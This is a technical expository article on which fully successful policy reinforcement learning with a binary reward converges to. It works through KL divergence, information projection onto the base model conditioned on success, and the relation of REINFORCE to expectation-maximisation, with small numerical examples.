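# Which policy reinforcement learning converges to: KL-minimal solutions and information projection

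## Why does the reward not settle which policy is learned?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its actions and adjusting its parameters so that high-scoring actions become more probable. Developers of large language models apply it after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Where a program can check the result, as in arithmetic or coding, the score is often 1 for a correct response and 0 for anything else. Most such tasks have many correct responses, since a proof can take several routes and each route can be worded in many ways. Many policies therefore earn the same perfect score, and the score alone does not determine which of them a training run reaches.

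### Language models as policies

A policy is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A language model defines one by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) at each step. The probability π(y | x) of a response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In classical reinforcement learning, the policy usually starts from random parameters. With language models, it starts from a pretrained model that already has many abilities (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). This starting policy is the base model, written π0.

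The setting is also simpler than the classical one, in which a robot, for example, takes many actions in a row, and each changes its situation and may earn a reward. In the usual language-model set-up that Lambert describes, the whole response counts as a single action and earns one score, and the next prompt comes from a dataset regardless of the response. This reward is sparse, since a thousand-token derivation earns only one score, at its end, with no indication of which steps were good. Here the reward is also binary, with r(y) = 1 if y belongs to the set S of correct responses and r(y) = 0 otherwise.

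Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to raise the expected reward, J(θ) = Σ π(y | x) r(y), where the sum runs over all responses y. With a binary reward, this sum is the probability that a response is in S, which is the success rate.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the class of algorithms called REINFORCE, which adjust the weights of a network along the gradient of expected reward. The sum over all responses is far too long to compute, but the identity ∇π = π ∇log π turns its gradient into an average over the model's own responses:

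∇J(θ) = Σ r(y) ∇π(y | x) = E[ r(y) ∇log π(y | x) ]

The algorithm samples a response, scores it, and moves the parameters in the direction that makes the response more probable, by an amount proportional to the score. Wrong responses contribute nothing to the update, and all correct responses have the same weight. Because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, the same score multiplies every token's contribution, whether the token belongs to a useful step or a wasted one.

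An estimate from a few samples is noisy. To reduce the noise, practitioners subtract a baseline b, typically the mean reward. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) gives the resulting update for N sampled responses and a learning rate η:

θ ← θ + (η/N) Σ (r_i − b) ∇log π(y_i | x)

If four responses out of eight are correct, the baseline is 0.5. Each correct response has weight +0.5 and each wrong one −0.5, so the update now makes wrong responses less likely as well as making correct ones more likely. A baseline that does not depend on the sampled response leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities add up to one and so E[∇log π] = Σ ∇π = ∇1 = 0. GRPO, the dominant algorithm for training language models on checkable tasks, is a policy-gradient method that scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt.

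### Many policies with the same score

Suppose a model is given the prompt "Name a prime number smaller than 6" and only ever answers with a number from 1 to 5. The answers 2, 3 and 5 are correct, and 1 and 4 are wrong. The base probabilities below come from an abstract five-answer example in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026).

| Policy | "2" | "3" | "5" | "1" | "4" | Expected reward |
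|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Always "2" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Even spread | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Base proportions kept | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last three policies behave quite differently but earn the same reward, as does any other policy that divides all its probability among "2", "3" and "5". These policies form a triangle whose corners are the three policies that each give only one answer, and the expected reward is 1 everywhere in it. Dymetman calls the objective "completely flat" over this set and concludes that pure REINFORCE has "no mechanism to prefer one over the other".

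Once the policy reaches the triangle, every sampled response earns 1, so the mean reward b is also 1, every weight r_i − b is zero, and the parameters stop changing, wherever in the triangle the policy is. Without a baseline, the expected update is still zero by the identity above, but individual samples keep moving the policy.

A real model only approaches the triangle, because the softmax function that produces its probabilities gives every answer a nonzero probability. In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved that exact gradient ascent on a softmax policy, with a separate parameter for each action in each state, converges to the best achievable expected reward as the parameters grow towards infinity. Their proof does not establish which policy the run approaches when several share the best expected reward.

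Something other than the reward must therefore determine which point of the triangle training reaches. The candidates are the base model, how the parameters determine the probabilities, the update rule, and the randomness of the samples. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is maximum-likelihood training on given responses, the person who chooses the responses is also a candidate.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) isolate this difference in *RL's Razor* with a small task called ParityMNIST. A network sees a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity, so an image of an 8 has five correct labels. They pretrained a three-layer network on labels drawn evenly from the correct five, then fine-tuned it with SFT or reinforcement learning. One SFT run used the label 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit. Another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. In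 the reinforcement-learning runs, any label of the right parity earned the reward. All of these procedures allow perfect accuracy, but only the SFT labels specify which correct policy the network should learn.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

To ask whether training ends near its starting point, one needs a measure of distance between policies. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions q and p,

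KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log( q(y) / p(y) )

The KL divergence KL(q‖p) is the average, over responses drawn from q, of the log ratio of the response's probability under q to its probability under p. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Swapping q and p can change its value, so it is not a distance in the strict sense.

A case with two outcomes shows how much the order matters. Group the answers to the prime-number prompt into "correct" and "wrong". The base model gives each outcome a probability of 0.5. If the trained policy is correct with probability 0.9, then KL(trained‖base) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37, with natural logarithms, while KL(base‖trained) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51. The gap widens as the success rate rises:

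| Success rate of trained policy | KL(trained‖base) | KL(base‖trained) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 1 | 0.69 | infinite |

The infinity in the last row comes from the term 0.5 log(0.5/0). KL(q‖p) is infinite whenever q gives some probability to a response that has zero probability under p. A fully successful policy gives zero probability to every wrong answer, but the base model doesn't, so KL(base‖trained) is infinite at every point of the triangle and cannot rank the policies there. KL(trained‖base) is finite as long as the base model gives some probability to every answer that the trained policy can produce. It distinguishes the three successful policies in the first table, which have identical rewards, with values of 2.30 (always "2"), 0.75 (even spread) and 0.69 (base proportions kept).

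The order of the arguments in a KL divergence is easy to get wrong, even for specialists. In an appendix, Shenfeld and colleagues define an ideal set of ParityMNIST labels as the minimiser of KL(base‖labels) among label distributions that are always correct. But if the base network gives any probability to a wrong label, as a softmax network does, this divergence is infinite for every such distribution. They presumably meant KL(labels‖base), the order they use in their lemma about the same kind of problem. The names "forward" and "reverse" don't help much, because their meaning depends on which distribution an author takes as the reference.

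### Two kinds of projection

Minimising a KL divergence over a set of distributions is called projection, by analogy with dropping a perpendicular from a point to a plane. KL divergence is asymmetric, so there are two kinds of projection, depending on whether the left or right argument is varied. The information projection, or I-projection, of a given p onto a set is the member q that minimises KL(q‖p). The moment projection, or M-projection, of a given q onto a set is the member p that minimises KL(q‖p).

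*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference with a distribution that has two peaks and a family of candidates that each have only one. The M-projection averages over the two peaks, while the I-projection concentrates on one of them. The same effect appears in a small calculation with a target that gives probabilities 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49 to the outcomes left, middle and right. The only two candidates are a one-sided distribution (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) and a flat one that gives each outcome a probability of one third.

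| Candidate | KL(target‖candidate), minimised by the M-projection | KL(candidate‖target), minimised by the I-projection |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 1.24 | 0.59 |
| Flat | 0.32 | 0.68 |

The M-projection is the flat candidate because its divergence averages over the target's outcomes. Nearly half of those fall on the right, where the one-sided candidate has almost no probability, so that candidate's divergence is large. The I-projection is the one-sided candidate because its divergence averages over the candidate's own outcomes. Missing the right-hand peak therefore adds little to the divergence, whereas the flat candidate adds more by putting a third of its probability in the nearly empty middle.

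Whether I-projection loses peaks depends on the family of candidates, though this result has led many people to associate I-projection with the loss. If the family had contained the target, both projections would have returned it, at a divergence of zero. Likewise, the I-projection of the base model onto the set of all fully successful distributions drops no correct answer. This projection is the base model conditioned on being correct, which is the last policy in the prime-number table.

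Computing the M-projection of q means minimising KL(q‖p) = E_q[log q] − E_q[log p] over p. The first term does not involve p, so this is equivalent to maximising the average log-probability under p of samples from q, which is maximum-likelihood fitting. SFT on responses drawn from q is therefore an attempt at the M-projection of q onto the policies the model can represent. Osa and colleagues note that the M-projection is often relatively easy to compute, while the I-projection often is not.

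### The claim under examination

Shenfeld and colleagues claim that policy-gradient training on a binary reward converges to the policy with the smallest KL(trained‖base) among the fully successful policies that the model can represent. They say this happens without a KL penalty, a term in the objective that lowers a policy's score as it moves away from the base model.

Shenfeld and colleagues published the paper in September 2025, with a convergence theorem to support the claim of a bias towards "KL-minimal solutions", and kept the claim in the abstract of the version for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The claim is interesting because their language-model experiments set the coefficient of the penalty for distance from the starting model to zero. Developers commonly add this penalty to stop the policy from drifting, as Lambert describes, so it would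 be unsurprising if a policy trained with it stayed close. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the closeness to on-policy data, because each update reweights responses that are already reasonably probable under the current model.

Dymetman is right that the expected reward gives no reason to end at one point of the triangle rather than another. But gradient ascent from a given start still ends somewhere, and it could in principle reach the closest point every time. The flatness of the objective is therefore compatible with the claim that it does, but support for that claim has to come from the steps that the algorithm takes, because the objective alone cannot provide it.

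Which policy reinforcement learning selects matters partly because of forgetting, the loss of older abilities when a model learns a new task. Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting tracks the KL divergence between the trained model and the base model, measured on the new task. If reinforcement learning selected the closest policy by itself, that would help explain why it damages older abilities less than SFT does in their experiments.

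The other is the diversity of answers. Researchers often measure it with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. Suppose that a base model has a 10% chance of solving each problem in a collection on any one attempt. Its pass@1 is 10%, and its pass@32 is 1 − 0.9³², or about 97%. If after training it always solves half of the problems and never solves the others, its pass@1 rises to 50%, but its pass@32 falls to 50%, because repeated attempts now give the same result. Dymetman cites several studies that report this pattern in milder form for models trained on checkable rewards, with pass@k at large k sometimes falling below the base model's. A policy that kept the base model's proportions among correct answers would preserve the variety of its solutions on the training prompts, so a widespread collapse of diversity is at least some evidence against the claim.

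## Which task-solving policy is closest to the base model?

Fix a prompt, and write s = π0(S) for the base model's success rate on it. Among the fully successful policies, the one with the smallest KL(trained‖base) is the filtered model, which is the base model conditioned on a correct response:

π0(y | S) = π0(y) / s for a correct response y, and 0 for a wrong one

Dividing by s makes the probabilities sum to one again without changing the relative probabilities of any two correct responses. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) proposes this distribution as the ideal target for training a model against a checker.

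The proof is short. Let q be any policy that is always correct. Every response that q can give has π0(y) = s · π0(y | S), so

KL(q‖π0) = Σ q(y) log( q(y) / [s · π0(y | S)] ) = KL(q‖π0(· | S)) − log s

The term −log s is the same for every q. The other term is zero if q is the filtered model and positive otherwise, so the filtered model is the unique minimiser. This makes it the I-projection of the base model onto the set of fully successful policies. Its divergence from the base model is −log s. Dymetman proves the result this way, as do Shenfeld and colleagues.

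If the base model succeeds half of the time, the minimum KL divergence for a fully successful policy, −log s, is 0.69 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). The minimum is 2.30 nats at a success rate of 10% and 4.61 at 1%, and each further tenfold drop in the success rate adds 2.30. These lower bounds hold for every training method, so a measured divergence is hard to interpret without the base success rate. For example, a fully successful policy at 5 nats is near the minimum if the base model solved the task 1% of the time, but at about seven times the minimum if it solved the task half of the time.

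In the prime-number example, the filtered model keeps the base model's proportions among the correct answers, (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0), and its KL divergence from the base model is 0.69 nats. A policy that always answers "3", which has a base probability of 0.22, has a divergence of −log 0.22 = 1.51 nats, and one that always answers "2" has a divergence of 2.30 nats. Each of these is the sum of the 0.69-nat minimum and the policy's divergence from the filtered model, which is 0.82 nats for "3" and 1.61 nats for "2".

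The filtered model keeps every correct answer the base model can give, and in this sense closeness to the base model preserves all its diversity, as Kruszewski and colleagues write. But the filtered model is not the most varied successful policy. The even spread over the three primes is more varied and only slightly further from the base model. The filtered model also keeps the base model's arbitrary tendencies. If the checker tests only final answers, derivations that reach the right answer by luck remain, in the same proportion to sound ones as before.

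### Sampling from the closest policy without training

Rejection sampling draws from the filtered model by sampling responses from the base model until one is correct. The probability that the first k − 1 attempts fail and the next one gives a particular correct response y is (1 − s)^(k−1) · π0(y). Summing over all k gives π0(y)/s, which is the filtered model's probability for y. Shenfeld and colleagues state as a lemma that rejection sampling is an I-projection.

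The procedure needs 1/s attempts on average, so the KL divergence from the base model is the logarithm of the expected number of attempts. Ten attempts correspond to 2.30 nats and a hundred to 4.61. Anyone with a checker and enough computing time can use the closest policy by retrying, without any training. Training is useful because the trained model can respond correctly on the first attempt without a checker.

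One way to train towards the filtered model is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which runs SFT on the responses that pass the check. Kruszewski and colleagues show that this method minimises KL(filtered‖trained), so it approximates the M-projection of the filtered model onto the policy class. With unlimited samples and a model that can represent the target, the best fit would be the filtered model itself. In practice, the pool of samples is finite and the model can overfit to it, and most responses from a weak base model fail the check and are discarded. Repeating the filtering and fitting with the newly trained model in place of the base model gives alternating projections of the kind Csiszár studied.

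The policy that filtering approximates depends on which model generated the responses. For their SFT runs on mathematics, Shenfeld and colleagues sampled up to 16 responses per prompt from DeepSeek R1, a separate reasoning model, and kept one with the right final answer, which gave them training data for 96% of the prompts. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning would use much the same filter, but on responses from the model being fine-tuned. Filtering R1's responses instead approximates the always-correct policy closest to R1. That policy may be far from the much smaller Qwen model they were fine-tuning.

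### Policies that succeed only some of the time

A softmax model never reaches a success rate of exactly 1, so we also need to know the closest policy at a lower success rate μ. KL(trained‖filtered) doesn't help, because it is infinite for any policy that gives some probability to a wrong response. Dymetman points out that this is true of every policy with full support, including the base model.

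The chain rule for KL divergence gives a finite comparison. One can describe a draw from a policy q in two stages: first whether the response is correct, with probability μ, and then which response it is within that group. Let W be the set of wrong responses. For a correct response, q(y) = μ · q(y | S) and π0(y) = s · π0(y | S), so the log ratio of the two is

log( q(y) / π0(y) ) = log(μ/s) + log( q(y | S) / π0(y | S) )

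Wrong responses have the same form, with 1 − μ, 1 − s and W in place of μ, s and S. Averaging over q gives

KL(q‖π0) = [ μ log(μ/s) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − s)) ] + μ · KL(q(· | S)‖π0(· | S)) + (1 − μ) · KL(q(· | W)‖π0(· | W))

The square bracket is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no (Bernoulli) distributions with success rates μ and s. It depends only on these two rates, so any policy that moves the success rate from s to μ must diverge from the base model by at least this amount. The last two terms are the extra divergence from changing the relative probabilities among the correct answers and among the wrong ones.

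The excess is zero only if the policy keeps the base model's proportions within both groups. The closest policy with success rate μ therefore multiplies the probability of every correct response by μ/s and that of every wrong one by (1 − μ)/(1 − s). This is the tilted distribution, proportional to π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β), with β chosen so that

exp(1/β) = [ μ/(1 − μ) ] / [ s/(1 − s) ]

The right-hand side is the factor by which the odds of success have grown. Going from a success rate of 0.5 to 0.9 raises the odds from 1 to 9, which corresponds to a β of about 0.46. In KL-penalised training, β is the strength of the penalty. Globerson and Tishby (2012), in *The Minimum Information Principle for Discriminative Learning*, give the same exponential form for I-projections onto any set of distributions defined by fixing the expected values of given functions. Here the only such function is the reward.

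The table applies the split to four policies for the prime-number prompt. Those with success rates of 0.93 and 0.98 come from Dymetman.

| Probabilities of "2", "3", "5", "1", "4" | Success rate | Unavoidable cost | Excess within correct | Excess within wrong | KL(trained‖base) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.180, 0.396, 0.324, 0.050, 0.050 (tilted) | 0.90 | 0.368 | 0 | 0 | 0.368 |
| 0.186, 0.409, 0.335, 0.028, 0.042 | 0.93 | 0.440 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.441 |
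| 0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.595 | 0.628 | 0 | 1.223 |
| 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.821 | none | 1.514 |

The policy with success rate 0.98 has moved most of its probability to "5", and this shift accounts for slightly more than half of its divergence. Unlike the base model, the policy with success rate 0.93 gives "4" more probability than "1", but the effect is tiny because its wrong answers have a total probability of only 0.07.

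Statisticians and philosophers know the same reweighting as Jeffrey's rule. Diaconis and Zabell (1982), in *Updating Subjective Probability*, illustrate it with a criminal case in which four defendants, two of them left-handed, are equally likely to be the thief. Evidence then makes it 80% probable that the thief is left-handed. If the evidence has no other bearing on the case, each left-handed defendant now has probability 0.4 and each of the others 0.1. The rule changes the probability of each group but keeps the proportions within it. Diaconis and Zabell note that the result is the closest distribution to the original with those group probabilities. When one group gets probability 1, the rule becomes ordinary conditioning, just as the tilted distribution becomes the filtered model when μ reaches 1.

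### The other order of the arguments

The same two-stage description works for KL(base‖trained):

KL(π0‖q) = [ s log(s/μ) + (1 − s) log((1 − s)/(1 − μ)) ] + s · KL(π0(· | S)‖q(· | S)) + (1 − s) · KL(π0(· | W)‖q(· | W))

Again, the bracket depends only on the two success rates, and the excess is zero only for the tilted distribution. So for any success rate strictly between 0 and 1, the tilted distribution minimises the KL divergence with its arguments in either order.

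As μ approaches 1, the minimum of KL(trained‖base) rises to −log s, while the minimum of KL(base‖trained) grows without limit because 1 − μ in its denominator goes to zero. In both cases, the minimiser approaches the filtered model. Shenfeld and colleagues define their ideal ParityMNIST labels through KL(base‖labels), and this definition still works as a limit because the closest nearly perfect labellings converge to the filtered one.

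The two orders of KL agree on the best policy but can rank the others differently. For example, a policy for the prime-number prompt might put 0.9 on "3", split 0.1 evenly between the wrong answers, and leave almost nothing for the other correct answers, "2" and "5". Its KL(trained‖base) stays near 1.11 nats however small the probabilities of "2" and "5" become. Its KL(base‖trained) grows without limit as they shrink, because the base model's probabilities for those two answers stay the same.

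### What the closest policy does at each token

A language model chooses one token at a time, so it can only match the filtered model through its next-token probabilities. Let h stand for the prompt and the tokens so far, and let V(h) be the probability that the base model, continuing from h, ends with a correct response. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the next token t, given that the response will turn out correct, is

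π0(t | h, S) = π0(t | h) · V(h, t) / V(h)

Here V(h, t) is the base model's chance of success after it adds t to h. Each token's new probability is therefore its base probability times the chance of success after the token, divided by the chance before it. Over a whole response the intermediate values of V cancel, leaving the final value divided by the initial value s. The final value is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one.

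Suppose the base model outputs two tokens. The first is either "guess" (probability 0.8) or "calculate" (0.2), and the second is the answer.

- After "guess", the model gives the only correct answer with probability 0.1.
- After "calculate", it gives one correct answer with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.3.

The base model succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. In the filtered model, "guess" has probability 0.8 × 0.1/0.26 ≈ 0.31 and "calculate" has 0.2 × 0.9/0.26 ≈ 0.69, so the most likely first token changes from "guess" to "calculate". After "guess", the correct answer has probability 0.1 × 1/0.1 = 1. After "calculate", the two correct answers have probabilities 0.6/0.9 ≈ 0.67 and 0.3/0.9 ≈ 0.33. The filtered model's total KL divergence from the base model is −log 0.26 = 1.35 nats, with 0.57 from the first token and 0.78 from the second.

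Another policy leaves the first token's probabilities unchanged and forbids only the wrong answers at the second. It is also always correct, but its KL divergence from the base model is 1.86 nats. This is because 80% of its responses still begin with "guess", and each of those then needs an answer that the base model would have given one time in ten, which adds 2.30 nats. The closest policy avoids much of this divergence by beginning with "guess" less often. To do the same, a trained model has to act on an accurate estimate of V at every step, including steps long before any visible error.

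Dymetman cites proofs that, for some base models and simple checkers, no model that generates text token by token can match the filtered model. When no policy in the class can match it, the KL-minimal policy is the fully successful policy in the class with the smallest KL(trained‖filtered), because the identity at the start of this section holds for every fully successful policy.

The closest policy in a restricted class need not be unique. For example, a class might contain only policies that choose two words independently of each other. The base model picks "yes" or "no" with equal probability each time, and a response is correct if the two words match. The filtered model gives "yes yes" and "no no" a probability of 0.5 each, and its KL divergence from the base model is 0.69 nats, but independent choices cannot produce that distribution. Only two policies in the class always succeed, one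 that always answers "yes yes" and one that always answers "no no". Each has a KL divergence of log 4 = 1.39 nats from the base model, so they tie for closest, and each has lost one of the two correct answers. Even if training finds the closest representable policy, it can therefore cause a severe loss of diversity.

### Many prompts, and prompts that the base model never solves

Training uses many prompts, and each has its own filtered model. Kruszewski and colleagues define the target separately for each prompt, dividing by that prompt's base success rate s, and average the divergences over prompts. The minimum average divergence for full success is then the average of −log s over prompts, which is larger than −log of the average success rate unless all prompts are equally hard. For example, if the base model's success rate is 0.9 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, the average success rate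 is 0.5, and −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69 nats. The true minimum is (0.11 + 2.30)/2 ≈ 1.20 nats, and nearly all of it comes from the hard prompt.

Rejection sampling can also weight prompts unequally. If one samples equally often for both prompts and pools the correct responses, the pool holds nine times as many from the easy prompt. The responses to each prompt still follow that prompt's filtered model, but a maximum-likelihood fit gives the easy prompt nine times the weight. This makes no difference if the model can fit both prompts exactly, but it makes a more limited model fit the hard prompt less accurately.

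For an average success rate below 1, the policy with the lowest average KL from the base model multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every prompt. As Dymetman shows, the minimum KL needed for success rate μ on a prompt has a slope at μ equal to the logarithm of that factor. If the slopes differed between two prompts, lowering the success rate on the prompt with the steeper slope and raising it equally on the other would reduce the average KL without changing the average success rate. Multiplying the odds by 36 raises the success rates on the two prompts from 0.9 and 0.1 to about 0.997 and 0.8. The average success rate is then about 0.90, with an average KL of 0.73 nats. Reaching that same success rate on both prompts would require an average KL of about 0.88 nats.

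If the base success rate on a prompt is zero, the filtered model does not exist because there are no successes to condition on. The lemma of Shenfeld and colleagues therefore assumes a positive success rate. When the rate is zero, every correct response has zero probability under the base model, so KL(trained‖base) is infinite for every successful policy and none of them is the closest. One such prompt also makes the average KL over prompts infinite for any policy that solves every prompt.

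A softmax model's success rate is never exactly zero if a correct response is possible. Even a success rate of one in a billion defines a filtered model, with a KL divergence of 20.7 nats from the base model, but rejection sampling would need a billion attempts on average to produce one response from it. Training runs short of correct samples at much higher success rates. Shenfeld and colleagues sampled 64 responses per prompt in their language-model runs. A group of that size has a 47% chance of containing at least one correct response when the success rate is 1%, but only a 6% chance when it is 0.1%. A group contributes nothing to the update if its responses are all wrong or all correct. Early progress on a prompt whose sampled responses are all wrong therefore has to come through parameters it shares with easier prompts, and those changes need not preserve the base model's proportions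 among the prompt's correct responses.

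## How is reinforcement learning related to expectation-maximisation?

Repeated rejection-sampling fine-tuning alternates between filtering a model's responses and refitting the model to those that pass. This loop is a case of expectation-maximisation (EM), a method that Dempster, Laird and Rubin set out in 1977 for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. Policy-gradient training makes only a small move in the direction of EM's refitting step before filtering again. Shenfeld and colleagues treat the two procedures as equivalent in their convergence theorem, so it matters where they agree.

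### Success as an observed event

In the EM description of reinforcement learning, the hidden variable is the response and the observed event is the checker accepting it. Under a policy π, the probability of giving response y and succeeding is π(y) r(y). Summing this over all responses gives the success rate J(π). Maximising log J(π) is therefore maximum-likelihood fitting to a single observation, "success".

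The sum over responses sits inside the logarithm, which makes direct maximisation awkward. EM works with a lower bound instead. Let q be any distribution that is always correct. The identity that gave the closest policy to the base model holds for any other starting policy too, so with π in place of π0 it becomes

log J(π) = −KL(q‖π) + KL(q‖π(· | S))

The last term is never negative, so −KL(q‖π) is a lower bound on the log success rate. EM raises this bound by adjusting q and π in turn.

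- **E-step.** Hold the policy at π_t and choose q. The bound is highest, and equal to log J(π_t), when q is the current policy conditioned on success, q_t = π_t(· | S). This is the I-projection of π_t onto the always-correct distributions, by the same proof as for the base model.
- **M-step.** Hold q_t and choose the next policy π_{t+1} as the member of the policy class that minimises KL(q_t‖π). This is the M-projection of q_t, or maximum-likelihood fitting to the current policy's correct responses.

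Applying the identity to π_{t+1} and π_t, with q_t as the always-correct distribution both times, and subtracting gives the change in the log success rate:

log J(π_{t+1}) − log J(π_t) = [ KL(q_t‖π_t) − KL(q_t‖π_{t+1}) ] + KL(q_t‖q_{t+1})

The bracket is at least zero because π_{t+1} fits q_t at least as well as π_t does, and the last term is at least zero because it is a KL divergence, so the success rate cannot fall. This holds even if π_{t+1} is not the best possible fit, and statisticians call EM with such incomplete fits generalised EM. But the argument requires the exact q_t. With a finite sample of correct responses, the model can overfit and the success rate can drop.

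If the policy class contains every distribution, the first M-step returns the filtered model and EM finishes in one round. A restricted class takes longer. An example is the earlier class of policies that choose two words independently, each "yes" or "no", where a response is correct if the words match. The M-step sets each word's probability of "yes" to its frequency among the correct responses. If both probabilities start at 0.6, the success rate is 0.52 and 69% of the correct responses are "yes yes", so both probabilities rise to 0.69. In the next four rounds the success rate is 0.57, 0.72, 0.93 and 0.997, and the policy approaches one that always answers "yes yes".

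If each word starts with a probability of exactly 0.5 of being "yes", half of the correct responses are "yes yes" and half are "no no". Each word is then "yes" in half of the correct responses, so the M-step leaves the policy unchanged and the success rate stays at 0.5. The policy gradient is also zero at this point. EM therefore guarantees that the success rate never falls, but not that it reaches 1.

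### The gradient identity

The REINFORCE gradient weights ∇log π(y) by r(y) π_t(y), and by the definition of q_t this weight equals J(π_t) q_t(y). At the current parameters, therefore,

∇J = Σ r(y) π_t(y) ∇log π(y) = J(π_t) · Σ q_t(y) ∇log π(y)

The sum on the right is the gradient of the M-step's objective, the average log-probability of the current policy's correct responses. Ghosh, Machado and Le Roux (2020) prove this for positive rewards in *An operator view of policy gradient methods*, and Shenfeld and colleagues prove it for non-negative rewards. The REINFORCE gradient has the same direction as the M-step gradient but is J(π_t) times as long, so at a success rate of 1% it is one hundredth as long.

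With many prompts, the success-rate factor also affects the gradient's direction. When REINFORCE maximises the average success rate, it adds up the prompts' M-step gradients, weighting each by that prompt's success rate. This matches an M-step on a single pool of correct responses from all prompts, where easy prompts contribute more responses. An EM procedure that maximised the sum of the prompts' log success rates would weight all prompts equally.

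The methods also differ in how far the policy moves before the target is recomputed. Suppose the model in the prime-number example has one adjustable logit (the number that the softmax turns into a probability) for each answer. The E-step's target is the filtered model, which gives "2", "3" and "5" probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. A complete M-step adjusts the logits until the policy matches this target.

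One REINFORCE step with a learning rate of 1 raises the success rate from 0.50 to 0.55. It also changes the proportions among the correct answers from (0.200, 0.440, 0.360) to (0.192, 0.448, 0.360), because the gradient for each correct answer's logit is proportional to that answer's probability. Continuing an M-step to convergence would undo this change, since the target stays fixed and the share of "2" returns to 0.20. REINFORCE computes its next target from the new policy, so the change becomes part of the target.

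Ghosh and colleagues therefore call the procedure with complete M-steps OP-REINFORCE and state that it is a different algorithm from REINFORCE. Language-model training is much closer to taking a single step than to completing the M-step. Shenfeld and colleagues set their GRPO runs to make one or two passes over each batch of samples before drawing a new one.

Adding a baseline b makes a single step differ more from a complete M-step. The baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but with the samples held fixed, it adds a term −b log π(y) to the objective for each wrong response. This term grows without limit as π(y) approaches zero, so the objective has no maximum. PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm that reuses its samples for several steps, clips its objective to prevent overly large updates.

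Another solution is to set every negative advantage (the reward minus the baseline) to zero, which keeps the reweighted policy a valid probability distribution. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) do this in *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* to train several agents that must cooperate. Their method outperformed strong baselines on 13 of 19 tasks and matched them on the rest. With a binary reward, this clipping leaves the E-step's target unchanged, because all correct responses keep the same positive weight. It does change the target when rewards are graded, by removing responses that score below average.

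### Graded rewards

For rewards between 0 and 1, r(y) can stand for the probability that a checker accepts y, and the derivation goes through almost unchanged. The lower bound is

log J(π) ≥ E_q[log r(y)] − KL(q‖π)

and the E-step's target is reward times policy, q_t(y) = r(y) π_t(y) / J(π_t). The same formula works for any non-negative reward, because dividing all rewards by a constant doesn't change the target. Ghosh and colleagues note that reading rewards as probabilities is controversial in many settings. With a checker that accepts or rejects, the reading is natural.

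Ghosh and colleagues show that the target's expected reward is J(π_t) multiplied by 1 + Var(r)/J(π_t)², where the variance is over the current policy's responses. With a binary reward, the variance is J(1 − J), so the target's expected reward is exactly 1. Graded rewards bring smaller gains. If a policy splits its probability evenly between a response worth 1 and one worth 0.5, its expected reward is 0.75 and the target's is 0.83. The target gives the better response two thirds of the probability, and after n rounds with exact M-steps the odds in its favour are 2^n to 1. Responses with equal rewards keep their original proportions relative to each other. When the policy is nearly deterministic, the variance is close to zero and progress almost stops, whether or not the policy is good.

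Adding a constant to every reward does not change the expected policy gradient, but it does change the EM update. If correct answers in the prime-number example earned 2 and wrong ones 1, the target would give the correct answers a total probability of two thirds, and a complete M-step would raise it no further. Ghosh and colleagues report Le Roux's earlier result that such a shift is equivalent to adding a KL term, which may slow convergence.

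### From relative payoffs to language models

Dayan and Hinton established the connection in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning* (1997) while explaining an older algorithm, Hinton's 1989 relative payoff procedure. A network of independent on–off units produces an action, and each unit's new probability of being on is the average of its past states, weighted by reward. The two-word example above is the same procedure with two units. The procedure does not follow a gradient and can change the parameters a lot in one update. Dayan and Hinton mapped it onto EM to show when such large changes are guaranteed to increase the average reward.

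Robotics researchers took up the idea because trial and error on a physical robot is slow and random behaviour can damage it. Peters and Schaal generalised the EM framework of Dayan and Hinton in *Reinforcement learning by reward-weighted regression for operational space control* (2007). Their method first weights the robot's sampled actions by reward, then fits the policy to those actions by weighted regression, a standard statistical problem.

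Multiplying by the reward can discard most of the sample when a few actions earn far more than the rest. Peters, Mulling and Altun (2010), in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, argued that policy improvements often lose information in this way and that limiting the loss could prevent many cases of premature convergence. Their method finds the distribution with the highest expected reward within a fixed KL divergence of the previous data. The solution multiplies each action's probability by an exponential of its advantage, and the method then fits the policy to the reweighted data.

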